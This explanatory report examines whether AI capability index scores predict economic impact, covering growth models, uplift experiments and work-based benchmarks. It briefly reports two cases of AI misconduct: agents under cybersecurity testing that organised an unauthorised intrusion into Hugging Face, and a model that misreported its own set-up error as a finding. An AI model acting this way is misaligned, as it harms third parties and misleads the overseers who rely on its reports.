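Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a milder version of this idea to the US economy. In their model, a plentiful supply of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, written here as ε, measures how easily it can do so, and total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((ε − 1)/ε))^(ε/(ε − 1))

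Jones and Tonetti set ε below 1, which makes every task essential. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. The partial speed-up formula is the special case in which ε is one half, all tasks start equal, and AI multiplies the output of a share s of them by k while nothing else changes. Total output then rises by a factor of 1/((1 − s) + s/k).

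Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites two of Jones and Tonetti's numbers. Making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times as productive raises total output by less than 1%, but making them a tenth as productive cuts it by 68% at first. The size of the loss depends heavily on the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.2 reproduces the 68%, but an elasticity of 0.5 would give a loss of about 8%. The gain stays below 1% in both cases.

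Jones and Tonetti also used the model to estimate how much past growth came from automation. To find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Automating a task brings no gain at first, because firms switch when a machine costs the same as a person. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving.

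If machines had kept improving but had done only the tasks they already did in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. In the partial speed-up formula, raising k for a fixed s did little, and most of the growth depended on raising s. The 87% figure depends on the accuracy of ChatGPT's history of automation, but the direction of the result follows from weak links.

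Jones and Tonetti simulate two cases of future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes, with incomes becoming infinite in the model around 2060. These figures come from the version of 29 March 2026, in which Jones and Tonetti warn that the numbers may change. Growth speeds up in both cases because automation produces ideas, which produce more automation, but the explosion happens only when machines take over the last weak links. For decades before that, very large improvements in the machines make a modest difference to output.

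The tightness of a bottleneck also depends on where workers go when AI takes over their tasks. If AI took over 90% of tasks and everyone moved to the remaining 10%, each of those tasks would have ten times as many workers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, shows that the faster workers move, the weaker the bottleneck. An accountant can't become an electrician in a week, so a sudden gain in capability may raise output less at first than the same gain spread over ten years.

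### Competence without coordination

Most benchmarks test a model working alone, but most work takes place in organisations. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) distinguish two abilities that matter to a firm. Competence, or skill at tasks such as coding, raises output per worker by the same factor in a firm of any size. Coordination, the ability to work with others, determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals cancel out the benefits of dividing the work.

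In their worked example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, 2/(1/a + 1/b), so a low score in either skill pulls it down. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 4 at both would have a competence of 4, which is less than the team's. Its developer could report that it had more than double the competence of any one person, but a firm with a good mix of staff might have no use for it.

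Coordination has a much less even effect. If y is the average coordination score of a firm's members, the most productive size for the firm in this example is

1.75/(1 − y) − 1

The most productive firm has 6 workers at a coordination score of 0.75, 16 or 17 at 0.9, and 174 at 0.99. At 1 or above, a larger firm is always more productive. Making AI superhuman at both coding and writing lowers production costs, but the most productive AI firm still has about seven copies of the model. With a coordination score above 1, a single AI firm can take over a large market, even if the AI is no better than people at the tasks.

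The effect on workers also depends on which ability improves. In one simulation, Imas and colleagues hold AI coordination at 0.96. As they raise both task skills from 3 to 3.4, a mixed firm gradually replaces its coders and writers. In another simulation, they hold the skills at 4 and raise coordination. When coordination reaches about 0.85, AI firms undercut the firms that employ only people, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once.

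Imas and colleagues suggest that poor coordination helps explain why rapid progress in AI has so far changed the economy relatively little. They cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because of problems such as misunderstandings and lost information, and others in which adding agents made performance on sequential planning 39% to 70% worse. Noam Brown of OpenAI attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. But Imas and colleagues also describe an incident in which agents did coordinate on a large scale. In July 2026, agents undergoing cybersecurity tests set up their own message board, and 700 of them joined in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

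The numbers in the example are invented, and Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios aren't forecasts. The effect of crossing the threshold is also more gradual than it sounds. With a coordination score of 1.04, making an already large firm ten times larger raises output per worker by only about 10%, so the advantage becomes overwhelming only in an enormous market. The example mainly shows that the impact of a gain depends on which ability produced it. Ten extra points from better coding and mathematics may leave the organisation of work much as it was, while an improvement in teamwork that barely raises the index could change it a great deal.

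### When the bottleneck moves

Removing one bottleneck often exposes the next. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Some 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels and may include too many frequent users of AI. The survey also records scientists' impressions of how their work has changed and doesn't count discoveries.

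Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month. If AI increases the number its staff think of each month from ten to thirty, or even sixty, the laboratory still tests only ten. It gains if the model is also better at choosing which ten to test, since raising the success rate from one in ten to two in ten doubles the number of discoveries with no extra equipment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) lists this kind of selection, along with physical evidence, validation and trust, among the bottlenecks that would remain if AI did nearly all computer-based research better than people.

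Checking AI output also takes time. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Better models should need less checking, but only if scientists have good reason to trust them.

How much a field gains depends on how easily it can check results. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, but someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system to find out whether it works. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first for this reason, and that other sciences will follow only if they can make validation easier. The same ten-point gain in score can therefore produce many new theorems in mathematics while adding to the backlog of untested predictions in biology.

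Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions, estimates that current AI roughly doubles output in computational fields, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). It also estimates that AI could eventually multiply scientific output by up to 16, with laboratory work limiting the gains in biology and chemistry. By the partial speed-up formula, doubling the speed of research requires AI to help with at least half of the work, and a 16-fold gain requires it to help with at least 94%. Present use falls short of that. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages.

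### The pace of adoption

Organisations can also be slow to change how they work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society. But they argue that the pace of this transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the models improve. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster, but each drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulations and safety risks.

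The largest gains often require a new way of working, which a company can't buy along with the technology. *Ford Got Automation Right in the 1980s* (Yu, 2026) describes how Ford employed more than 500 people in North America to pay its suppliers. Clerks compared each purchase order with a delivery slip and an invoice, and Ford planned to buy a computer that would speed up the comparison and cut labour costs by about 20%. Then it discovered that Mazda's accounts payable department had five people. Mazda was a smaller company, but nowhere near 100 times smaller. A computer ten times as fast would have done little to close that gap, because each purchase would still have required comparing three documents.

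Slow adoption can delay the effect of each step without changing its size. If every firm took three years to make full use of a new model, and models improved by ten points a year, each step would have its usual effect three years late. The curve flattens when models improve faster than firms can adapt, because more and more capability goes unused. Slow adoption also makes the curve harder to measure, since the effect of a given score depends on how long people have had to work with the model. A comparison made a month after a model's release will underestimate its eventual value.

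People who expect faster change reply that overcoming bottlenecks is a kind of work that AI will learn to do. A capable enough AI could redesign a company's procedures, run its laboratory and draft its application to the regulator. If established firms were still too slow, new firms built around AI could take their customers, much as in Imas and colleagues' simulation. Kapoor and colleagues attribute a strong form of this view to many heads of AI companies, who expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles. They object that this view often ignores organisations, regulation and society.

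Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement over growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Both sides can accept that a few remaining bottlenecks can hold back the whole economy, and that removing them could release a great deal of growth. Much of their disagreement is about whether AI will take over the last essential tasks within a few years or only after several decades. Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because he expects automation to come sooner.

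The faster view is most convincing where the bottleneck is work, such as writing software or filling in forms. It is weaker where the delay comes from a law or from waiting for something to happen. A trial to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, however good the model that designed the drug. It could be shorter only if regulators accepted earlier evidence, such as computer simulations, and Kapoor and colleagues want research into that kind of reform.

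## How much faster do people work with each better model?

The most direct way to trace an impact curve is to give similar people models of different capability and measure how much they get done. A few experiments have come close. The Yale economist Ali Merali ran two, each with 13 models. METR timed programmers working with and without AI, and later compared two recent models on a single research task. All of them measure uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with a given AI system than without it or with an older one.

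### A straight line for translators

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators and gave each one of 13 language models or no AI. They translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and three more experienced translators graded every translation out of 7. Each translation with an average grade of at least 6 earned a $2 bonus, so translators earned more by working both quickly and well. A text took ten minutes on average without AI and just under seven with it.

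Merali ranked the models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, which is a rough stand-in for capability. With each tenfold increase in compute, translators took 12.3% less time, their grades rose by 0.25 points and their earnings per minute rose by 16.1%. Translators who had been slower than the median on a first text without AI took 21.1% less time per tenfold increase, while the faster ones took only 4.9% less.

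The 12.3% comes from a straight-line regression, in which each tenfold increase in compute saves the same 51 seconds, or 12.3% of the 414 seconds that AI users took on average. That can't continue for long, because after eight more tenfold increases a translation would take almost no time. Merali also ran a version in which each tenfold increase saves the same percentage, and the estimate fell to about 9%. The models spanned only a little over two tenfold increases, a range over which the straight line and the constant-percentage curve are nearly identical.

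The fitted line suggests that the first step, from no AI to some AI, helped these translators most. Merali estimates that a model trained with 10²³ operations brought 55% of the gain from the best model in the experiment, and one trained with ten times as much compute brought 73%. The best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI later set at 130 on the ECI.

### Does each year of progress save the same share of time?

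A year later, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) again used 13 models, this time with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks included choosing a steel supplier, interpreting a test of four website designs and correcting a junior colleague's report on the Greek economy. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and $30 if it was graded 5 or more out of 7. They used the models through a plain chat page and took about 26 minutes per task.

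Merali's main finding is that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. The regression behind it is

ln(time) = a + b × months + task effect

Here months is the number of months from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to the model's release, and the task effect allows each task its own typical length. The estimate of b is −0.0069, so using a model released a year later multiplies the time a task takes by exp(12 × −0.0069), or 0.92. Because the equation uses the logarithm of time, it assumes that each year cuts the time by the same percentage, about 8%. A 25-minute task would take 23 minutes with a model released one year later, 21.2 minutes after two years and 19.5 after three, so each year saves slightly fewer minutes than the last.

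The 8% partly reflects the difference between using AI and not using it, because Merali gave the people without AI a release date of month 0. Suppose four equal groups use either no AI or models released after 12, 24 and 36 months, and every group with AI takes 20% less time than the group without. The newest model is no better than the oldest, but this regression would still show time falling by 6.5% a year. The yearly gain from better models could therefore be smaller than 8%.

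Merali's regression on training compute avoids the problem by leaving out the people without AI. In that regression, ten times as much compute cuts time by an estimated 5.9%, equivalent to the 6.3% increase in speed that Merali reports. But the 95% interval runs from a cut of about 16% to an increase of about 6%, so the data are compatible with no effect. Merali also attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to better algorithms. The algorithm share is what remains after subtracting the compute estimate from the 8% yearly gain, so it has the weaknesses of both estimates.

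The data are probably too noisy to show a curve, even if the regression allowed one. If each year of progress saved two minutes instead of 8%, a 25-minute task would take 19 minutes after three years, only half a minute less than with the 8% saving. The standard errors in Merali's tables imply that individual times had a standard deviation of about 20 minutes. With roughly 24 people per model, the average time for each model is uncertain by about eight minutes in either direction.

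Merali also fits a straight line to earnings, with each year of progress adding about $14 an hour in base pay. But the base pay for each task was fixed, so if task time fell by a constant percentage each year, hourly earnings would rise by a larger amount each year. The two regressions therefore imply differently shaped curves, and the experiment's data are too noisy to show which is right.

The gain from having any AI at all is also less certain than it looks. Merali reports that AI raised base earnings per minute by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24, but the $0.69 appears to be the regression's baseline for one reference task. People without AI earned a simple average of $0.98 a minute, and the gain over that average was 50%. The average time fell only from 26.7 minutes to 25, so a minority of very fast workers may account for much of the rise in earnings per minute.

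This affects the study's forecast that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. Merali starts from the 81%, assumes task time falls by 8% a year for five years, and multiplies the result by the share of tasks exposed to AI and by labour's share of costs. Starting from 50% instead lowers the forecast to about 14%.

With bonuses included, AI added $1.58 a minute to earnings on analytical tasks and $0.34 on tasks that required tools such as spreadsheets or email, though the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Merali also finds that newer models cut time by close to 10% a year on both types of task, after adjusting for the participants' backgrounds. Without that adjustment, the estimates are 10.7% for analytical tasks and 4.8% for the others. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that AI helped more with analysis, but little evidence that each further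 improvement in the models sped up analysis more than the other tasks.

### Better answers that people didn't use

Graders also marked the answers that models gave to the analytical tasks without human help. These answers improved by about half a grade with each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged over 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 working alone and about 4.35 working with AI, however good their model was.

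Merali infers that people can improve only answers that are slightly better than their own. Users of weak models raised the models' scores from between 3.3 and 3.7 to about 4.3, while users of the strongest models lowered them from between 5 and 6 to about the same level. Many users of the strongest models would have been more likely to earn the $15 bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

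The flat trend in assisted grades is an uncertain estimate, but it probably does differ from the trend in the models' own answers. The 95% interval for the effect of tenfold compute on assisted grades ranges from a fall of 0.33 to a rise of 0.27, which excludes the half-grade gain the models made alone. When Merali measures progress by release date instead of compute and includes people without AI at month 0, grades on the same tasks appear to rise by 0.38 a year. Much of that rise seems to come from the difference between people with AI and people without it.

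Other explanations besides Merali's are possible. Participants may have asked for help with parts of a task and put the answer together themselves, while the models answering alone produced the whole answer. Participants also had no training in when to trust a strong model. In the translation study, grades did rise with compute, perhaps because a fluent translator can easily recognise a good translation and leave it unchanged.

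On the same tasks, with the same models, the quality of the AI's own work rose steadily with compute, while the quality of the work people did with AI help hardly changed. An employer who kept a person in charge of the final version would therefore have gained little quality from upgrading, though the upgrade might still have saved time.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR asked experienced open-source programmers to list real tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%.

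*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

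Going from 19% more time to 18% less would mean the newer tools cut AI-assisted time by 31% in well under a year. If the two results are independent, the 95% interval for that improvement is roughly 5% to 50%. The 18% figure also covers only the ten people who came back after the first trial, while the 19% figure covers everyone in that trial.

The result of one such trial is a poor guide to the result of the next. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the 2025 result, assuming that the effect of AI varies between studies as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. If so, repeat trials could find that people using AI take anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even if the models never improved. The reanalysis estimates the probability of an average slowdown at between 66% and 79%, so a slowdown in one trial followed by a speedup in another is weak evidence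 that the tools got better.

METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because programmers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

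A trial can miss almost the entire benefit of AI if programmers withhold a few of the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to about 19, but if the programmer withholds the long task, the trial finds a saving of only 4%.

This bias grows as models improve, because programmers have more reason to avoid working without them. A series of such trials could therefore show impact growing more slowly with each better model even if it were really growing faster. METR expects the problem to worsen and thinks its estimates from the second trial are probably a lower bound.

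A shift in the baseline could instead inflate the measured time savings. *Cyborg evals* argues that software engineers who have grown used to AI are now slower without it than engineers were before. If a task takes eight hours with AI in both 2024 and 2026, but the time without AI rises from eight hours to ten, the measured saving goes from nothing to 20% even though the model hasn't improved.

METR's researchers had trouble recording task times because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Others said the quality of their finished work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

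AI can also change which tasks people choose. In May 2026, METR distinguished uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. For example, an analyst who used to write four reports a week, at ten hours each, might use AI to write a report in eight hours and build a dashboard in two hours instead of 40. The analyst now spends a 40-hour week on three reports and eight dashboards. The old week's work would now take 32 hours, an uplift of 1.25 times, while the new week's work would have taken 350 hours without AI, an uplift of 8.75 times. If a report is worth $1,000 and a dashboard $300, the uplift in value is only 1.35 times.

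In another study that month, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warns that there are reasons to doubt the size of these estimates, and its first trial had already shown how unreliable programmers' own estimates could be.

### One task, two models

In February, METR listed several alternatives, one of which was to give everyone the same task. It tried a version of this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further on new data.

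People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, which made them 1.8 times as fast. Merali found that each year of model progress cut working time by 8%. At that rate, an equally large cut would take about seven years.

This design solves two of the problems with the programmer trials. Nobody has to work without AI, and participants can't hold back the tasks where AI would help most. It also measures the difference between one model and a better one, which is what we need to draw an impact curve. But it covers a single task, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

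The factor of 1.8 also depends on the target, because when progress on a task levels off, a small difference in the result can look like a large difference in speed. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time from 100 minutes to 42 in the first 4.4 hours, and only to 40 by the end of the day. If people with Fable 5 get it to 40 minutes in 4.4 hours, they are 1.8 times as fast, although their script is only two minutes faster than the other group's was at 4.4 hours. The pilot also counts only active human work, so the saving in total elapsed time could be larger or smaller.

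### What is one ECI point worth?

The studies can't all be put on a common scale by dividing each result by the ECI gap between the models, because Merali's 2025 paper doesn't name its 13 models and the programmers in METR's trials used a changing mix of tools. The translation study's top score is known to be 130, but the study reports its results by training compute. The table therefore shows how much working time each ECI point would save if the improvement in the first column amounted to 5, 10 or 20 points.

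| Improvement in the AI | Cut in working time | Per point, 5-point gap | Per point, 10-point gap | Per point, 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year of progress, professionals | 8% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Tenfold compute, translators | 12.3% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Early to late 2025, returning programmers | 31% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, research task | 45% | 11.3% | 5.8% | 2.9% |

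The 20-point column is probably the closest for the professionals. The ECI's two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are 20 points apart and were released 14 months apart, a rate of about 17 points a year. At that rate, each point saved the professionals about 0.5% of their time. For METR's pilot to give the same value per point, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 would have to be about 120 points apart, six times the gap between the reference models. Even if we compare the pilot's lowest value per point with the professionals' highest, the pilot's is nearly twice as high.

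The pilot used much newer models, but the studies differ in nearly everything else too, so comparing them doesn't establish that a point is worth more at the top of the scale. Reading the instructions and writing up the answer take up a good part of a 25-minute memo, and a better model can't shorten that part much. An eight-hour search for a faster program leaves more room for a model's ideas to help. Merali's chat page also gave the models few tools, which Merali warns may understate what they can do on tasks that require tools. If recent models have improved most at using tools, much of their progress would not show up in such an experiment.

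The speedup also depends on who is using the model. Among the translators, slower workers gained over four times as much from extra compute as faster ones did, with the same models and texts. The ratio between returning programmers and professionals would be smaller than that if both groups had upgraded by 10 ECI points in the same kind of work, but that comparison doesn't hold the models and tasks constant. Differences between studies in the gain per point may therefore reflect who took part more than where the models stood on the scale.

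Dividing by the gap also assumes that every point within it is worth the same, which is the assumption in question. Comparing two models gives only the average saving per point. If one point in a ten-point gap carried the model past a critical level and produced the entire 45% saving, the other nine would be worth nothing, but the table would still show 5.8% for each point.

Even with three evenly spaced models, a study would need about 2,500 people per model to show that the second step saves two minutes more than the first, if times varied as much as in Merali's 2025 experiment. Having each person work with all three models on comparable tasks would probably reduce that number, because each person's speed would then affect all three results alike.

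## Do models with the same index score do real work equally well?

An impact curve gives one outcome for each score, so it works only if models with the same score are about equally useful. If their usefulness varies widely, an index point has no fixed impact, and the curve describes at best an average over models. Epoch AI ran an unusually direct test of this by giving its own staff's work to models at the top of its index.

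### Epoch's own work

The test grew out of Epoch researcher Anson Ho's attempt to automate his own job. The AI agents he tried failed every task, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on a larger version that covers work from across the organisation. Its 11 tasks include graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

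Epoch then graded the results by hand against a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A model's score is the average share of these requirements it met across the tasks. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on Epoch AI's own work with an average of 65% each, even though Astra scored higher on the ECI (169 to Fable's 166 on 23 October). Three points is about 11 weeks of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch has measured at the frontier since September 2024. Even so, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* a 99% probability that Astra was the more capable model.

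The next round produced the opposite mismatch. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 had set an ECI record of 174 and GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

| Company | October: ECI, work score | November: ECI, work score | Rise in ECI | Rise in work score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 166, 65% | 174, 82% | 8 | 17 |
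| OpenAI | 169, 65% | about 174, 65% | about 5 | 0 |

At face value, Anthropic's models gained about two percentage points of work quality for each ECI point, and OpenAI's gained none. This comparison holds only if Epoch used the same tasks and rubric both times, and it may not have. Epoch had already dropped one task before October because a model could do it. If the November test was harder, both companies' models improved by more than the table shows.

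Comparing the two companies within each round avoids this problem. In October, the company that led by three ECI points did no better at the work. In November, the companies tied on the ECI but were 17 percentage points apart at the work. A change in the test's difficulty between rounds couldn't make both results fit a single curve relating ECI scores to impact.

Chance might explain part of the 17-point gap. The October test used 11 tasks with one attempt at each, so luck alone could move an average a good deal. If a model's mark on a task typically varies by 20 percentage points from one attempt to the next, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 34 points. If it varies by only 10, the interval is about 9 to 25. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and it comes from the work of a single research organisation whose staff also did the marking.

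GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the same two models in a different order. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law, biology and trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it bad at software engineering, and described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. Fable's lead at Epoch therefore doesn't mean that the ECI simply underrates it. Which model is more useful depends on the work, and an employer would also have to consider the difference in price.

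### Why 65% is a failed task

A score of 65% doesn't mean a model can take over 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that if an employee had submitted these results, Epoch would have rejected each one or sent it back for revision. A model also tends to meet the easier requirements first. In research design, for example, the models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

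One missed requirement can undermine an entire report. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output length too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The report may have met most of the rubric's other requirements, but its main conclusion was wrong, and a reader would have had to check the set-up to notice. In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

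In November, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which tied on the ECI, also tied at zero if we count only task automation, meaning work that Epoch would accept with no human edits.

The 17-point gap matters to someone who has to repair the work. On a task with 20 requirements, a model that meets 65% leaves seven to fix, and one that meets 82% leaves three or four. Fixing those three or four may take more than half as long as fixing the seven, because they are probably the hard ones. Under the delegation rule described earlier, neither draft is worth having if checking and repairing it takes more work than doing the task by hand.

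Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch had kept the task as a twelfth with full marks, the model's average would have risen only from 65% to 68%, even though this was the only task in the test that Epoch had begun to hand over. The model earned its 65% on work that a person still had to finish.

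A model can become useful sooner to a buyer who accepts lower-quality work. Hong found that two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an employee. A company that now buys such analyses from contractors could therefore save money by using a model that isn't good enough for a company that needs employee-quality work.

### What one number hides

Two models can reach the same general score with different strengths. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity for models with results from at least two benchmarks in the field. These indices use the same units as the main index, so a mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect of a model with a general score of 170.

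Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives estimates from before the October scores above, when GPT-6 Astra stood at 166 on the general index and Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. A software company that chose by the general index would have picked Astra, even though it scored three points lower than Fable in software engineering. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress at the frontier. This gap may partly explain why Astra's lead on the general index brought no advantage at Epoch, where the tasks included building data tools but no advanced mathematics.

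Models with equal scores sometimes perform equally well. On 23 October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had a general ECI of 169, and both scored 171 in cybersecurity. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards for professional work, lists their scores on accounting tasks that require several programs as 61.8% and 57.9%, respectively. Each score has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

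Even an index for a single field averages over skills that clients may value differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on long office assignments. Astra's overall rating was about 90 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Its analysis was much better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse. In Lee's estimates, Astra was four ECI points ahead of Sol. A client who needs a sound valuation would prefer Astra, but one who needs slides and can check the figures might prefer Sol.

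Models with equal scores on a public benchmark can also differ because one of them has trained for that benchmark. Hong and colleagues compare this with teaching a school pupil to pass a particular exam. Mercor's results give some idea of how large the effect might be. Mercor wrote new questions for BrowseComp, a public benchmark in which models search the web for facts that are hard to find, and published each model's score on the original and on the extended version:

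| Model | Original BrowseComp | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.8% | 48.2% |

Sonnet and DeepSeek were less than one percentage point apart on the original test and 25 points apart on the extended version. Harder questions could explain why every model's score fell, but not by themselves why one fell so much further than the other. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in skill that a nearly saturated test couldn't show. Either way, someone who knew only the original scores would have expected the two models to be equally good at finding information. On CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, new questions lowered the scores of the three best models by similar amounts, so the problem varies between benchmarks. An index built from dozens of benchmarks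 reduces the effect of distortion in any one test, but not the effect of a general tendency to train models for public tests.

### One generation of models, three tests of paid work

The gap between scores and usefulness might disappear if tests consisted of work that people are paid to do. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three benchmarks of this kind: OpenAI's GDPval, Mercor's APEX-Agents, and the Remote Labor Index from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI.

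| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Kind of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Freelance design, video, audio and 3D projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Marking | Experts compare AI and human work | An AI checks facts against a rubric | Experts compare AI and human work |
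| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

In February 2026, the best models seemed close to the maximum score on GDPval but scored very low on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 4.6 held the top scores on APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. It had no official GDPval score, but on Artificial Analysis's version of that test it did much better than GPT-5.2, which scored 71% on the official one. Depending on which of the three tests they used, someone could have reached very different conclusions about how close Claude Opus 4.6 was to doing office work.

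Task length explains only part of the difference. APEX-Agents tasks take people less than a third as long as GDPval tasks, yet models did much worse on them. GDPval supplies only the files a task needs, while in APEX-Agents the model has to find them among duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. For example, to calculate what shareholders would receive if a company became a property trust, the model must pick out that company's papers from a shared drive. Mercor also revised the APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder for AI, so they may be less typical of the work in those professions.

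Remote Labor Index projects are real jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do, at an average price of $600. In one, the freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. These projects take a long time largely because they contain many small details. They aren't necessarily worth more than the shorter tasks, since two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more than $600.

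The tools available to the models also held down their scores. Photoshop and other professional programs don't run on the Linux computers the models used, so the models had to work with less capable substitutes. In early tests, they also had only an hour per project. These restrictions were probably not the main problem, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after the developers extended the time limit and installed more software.

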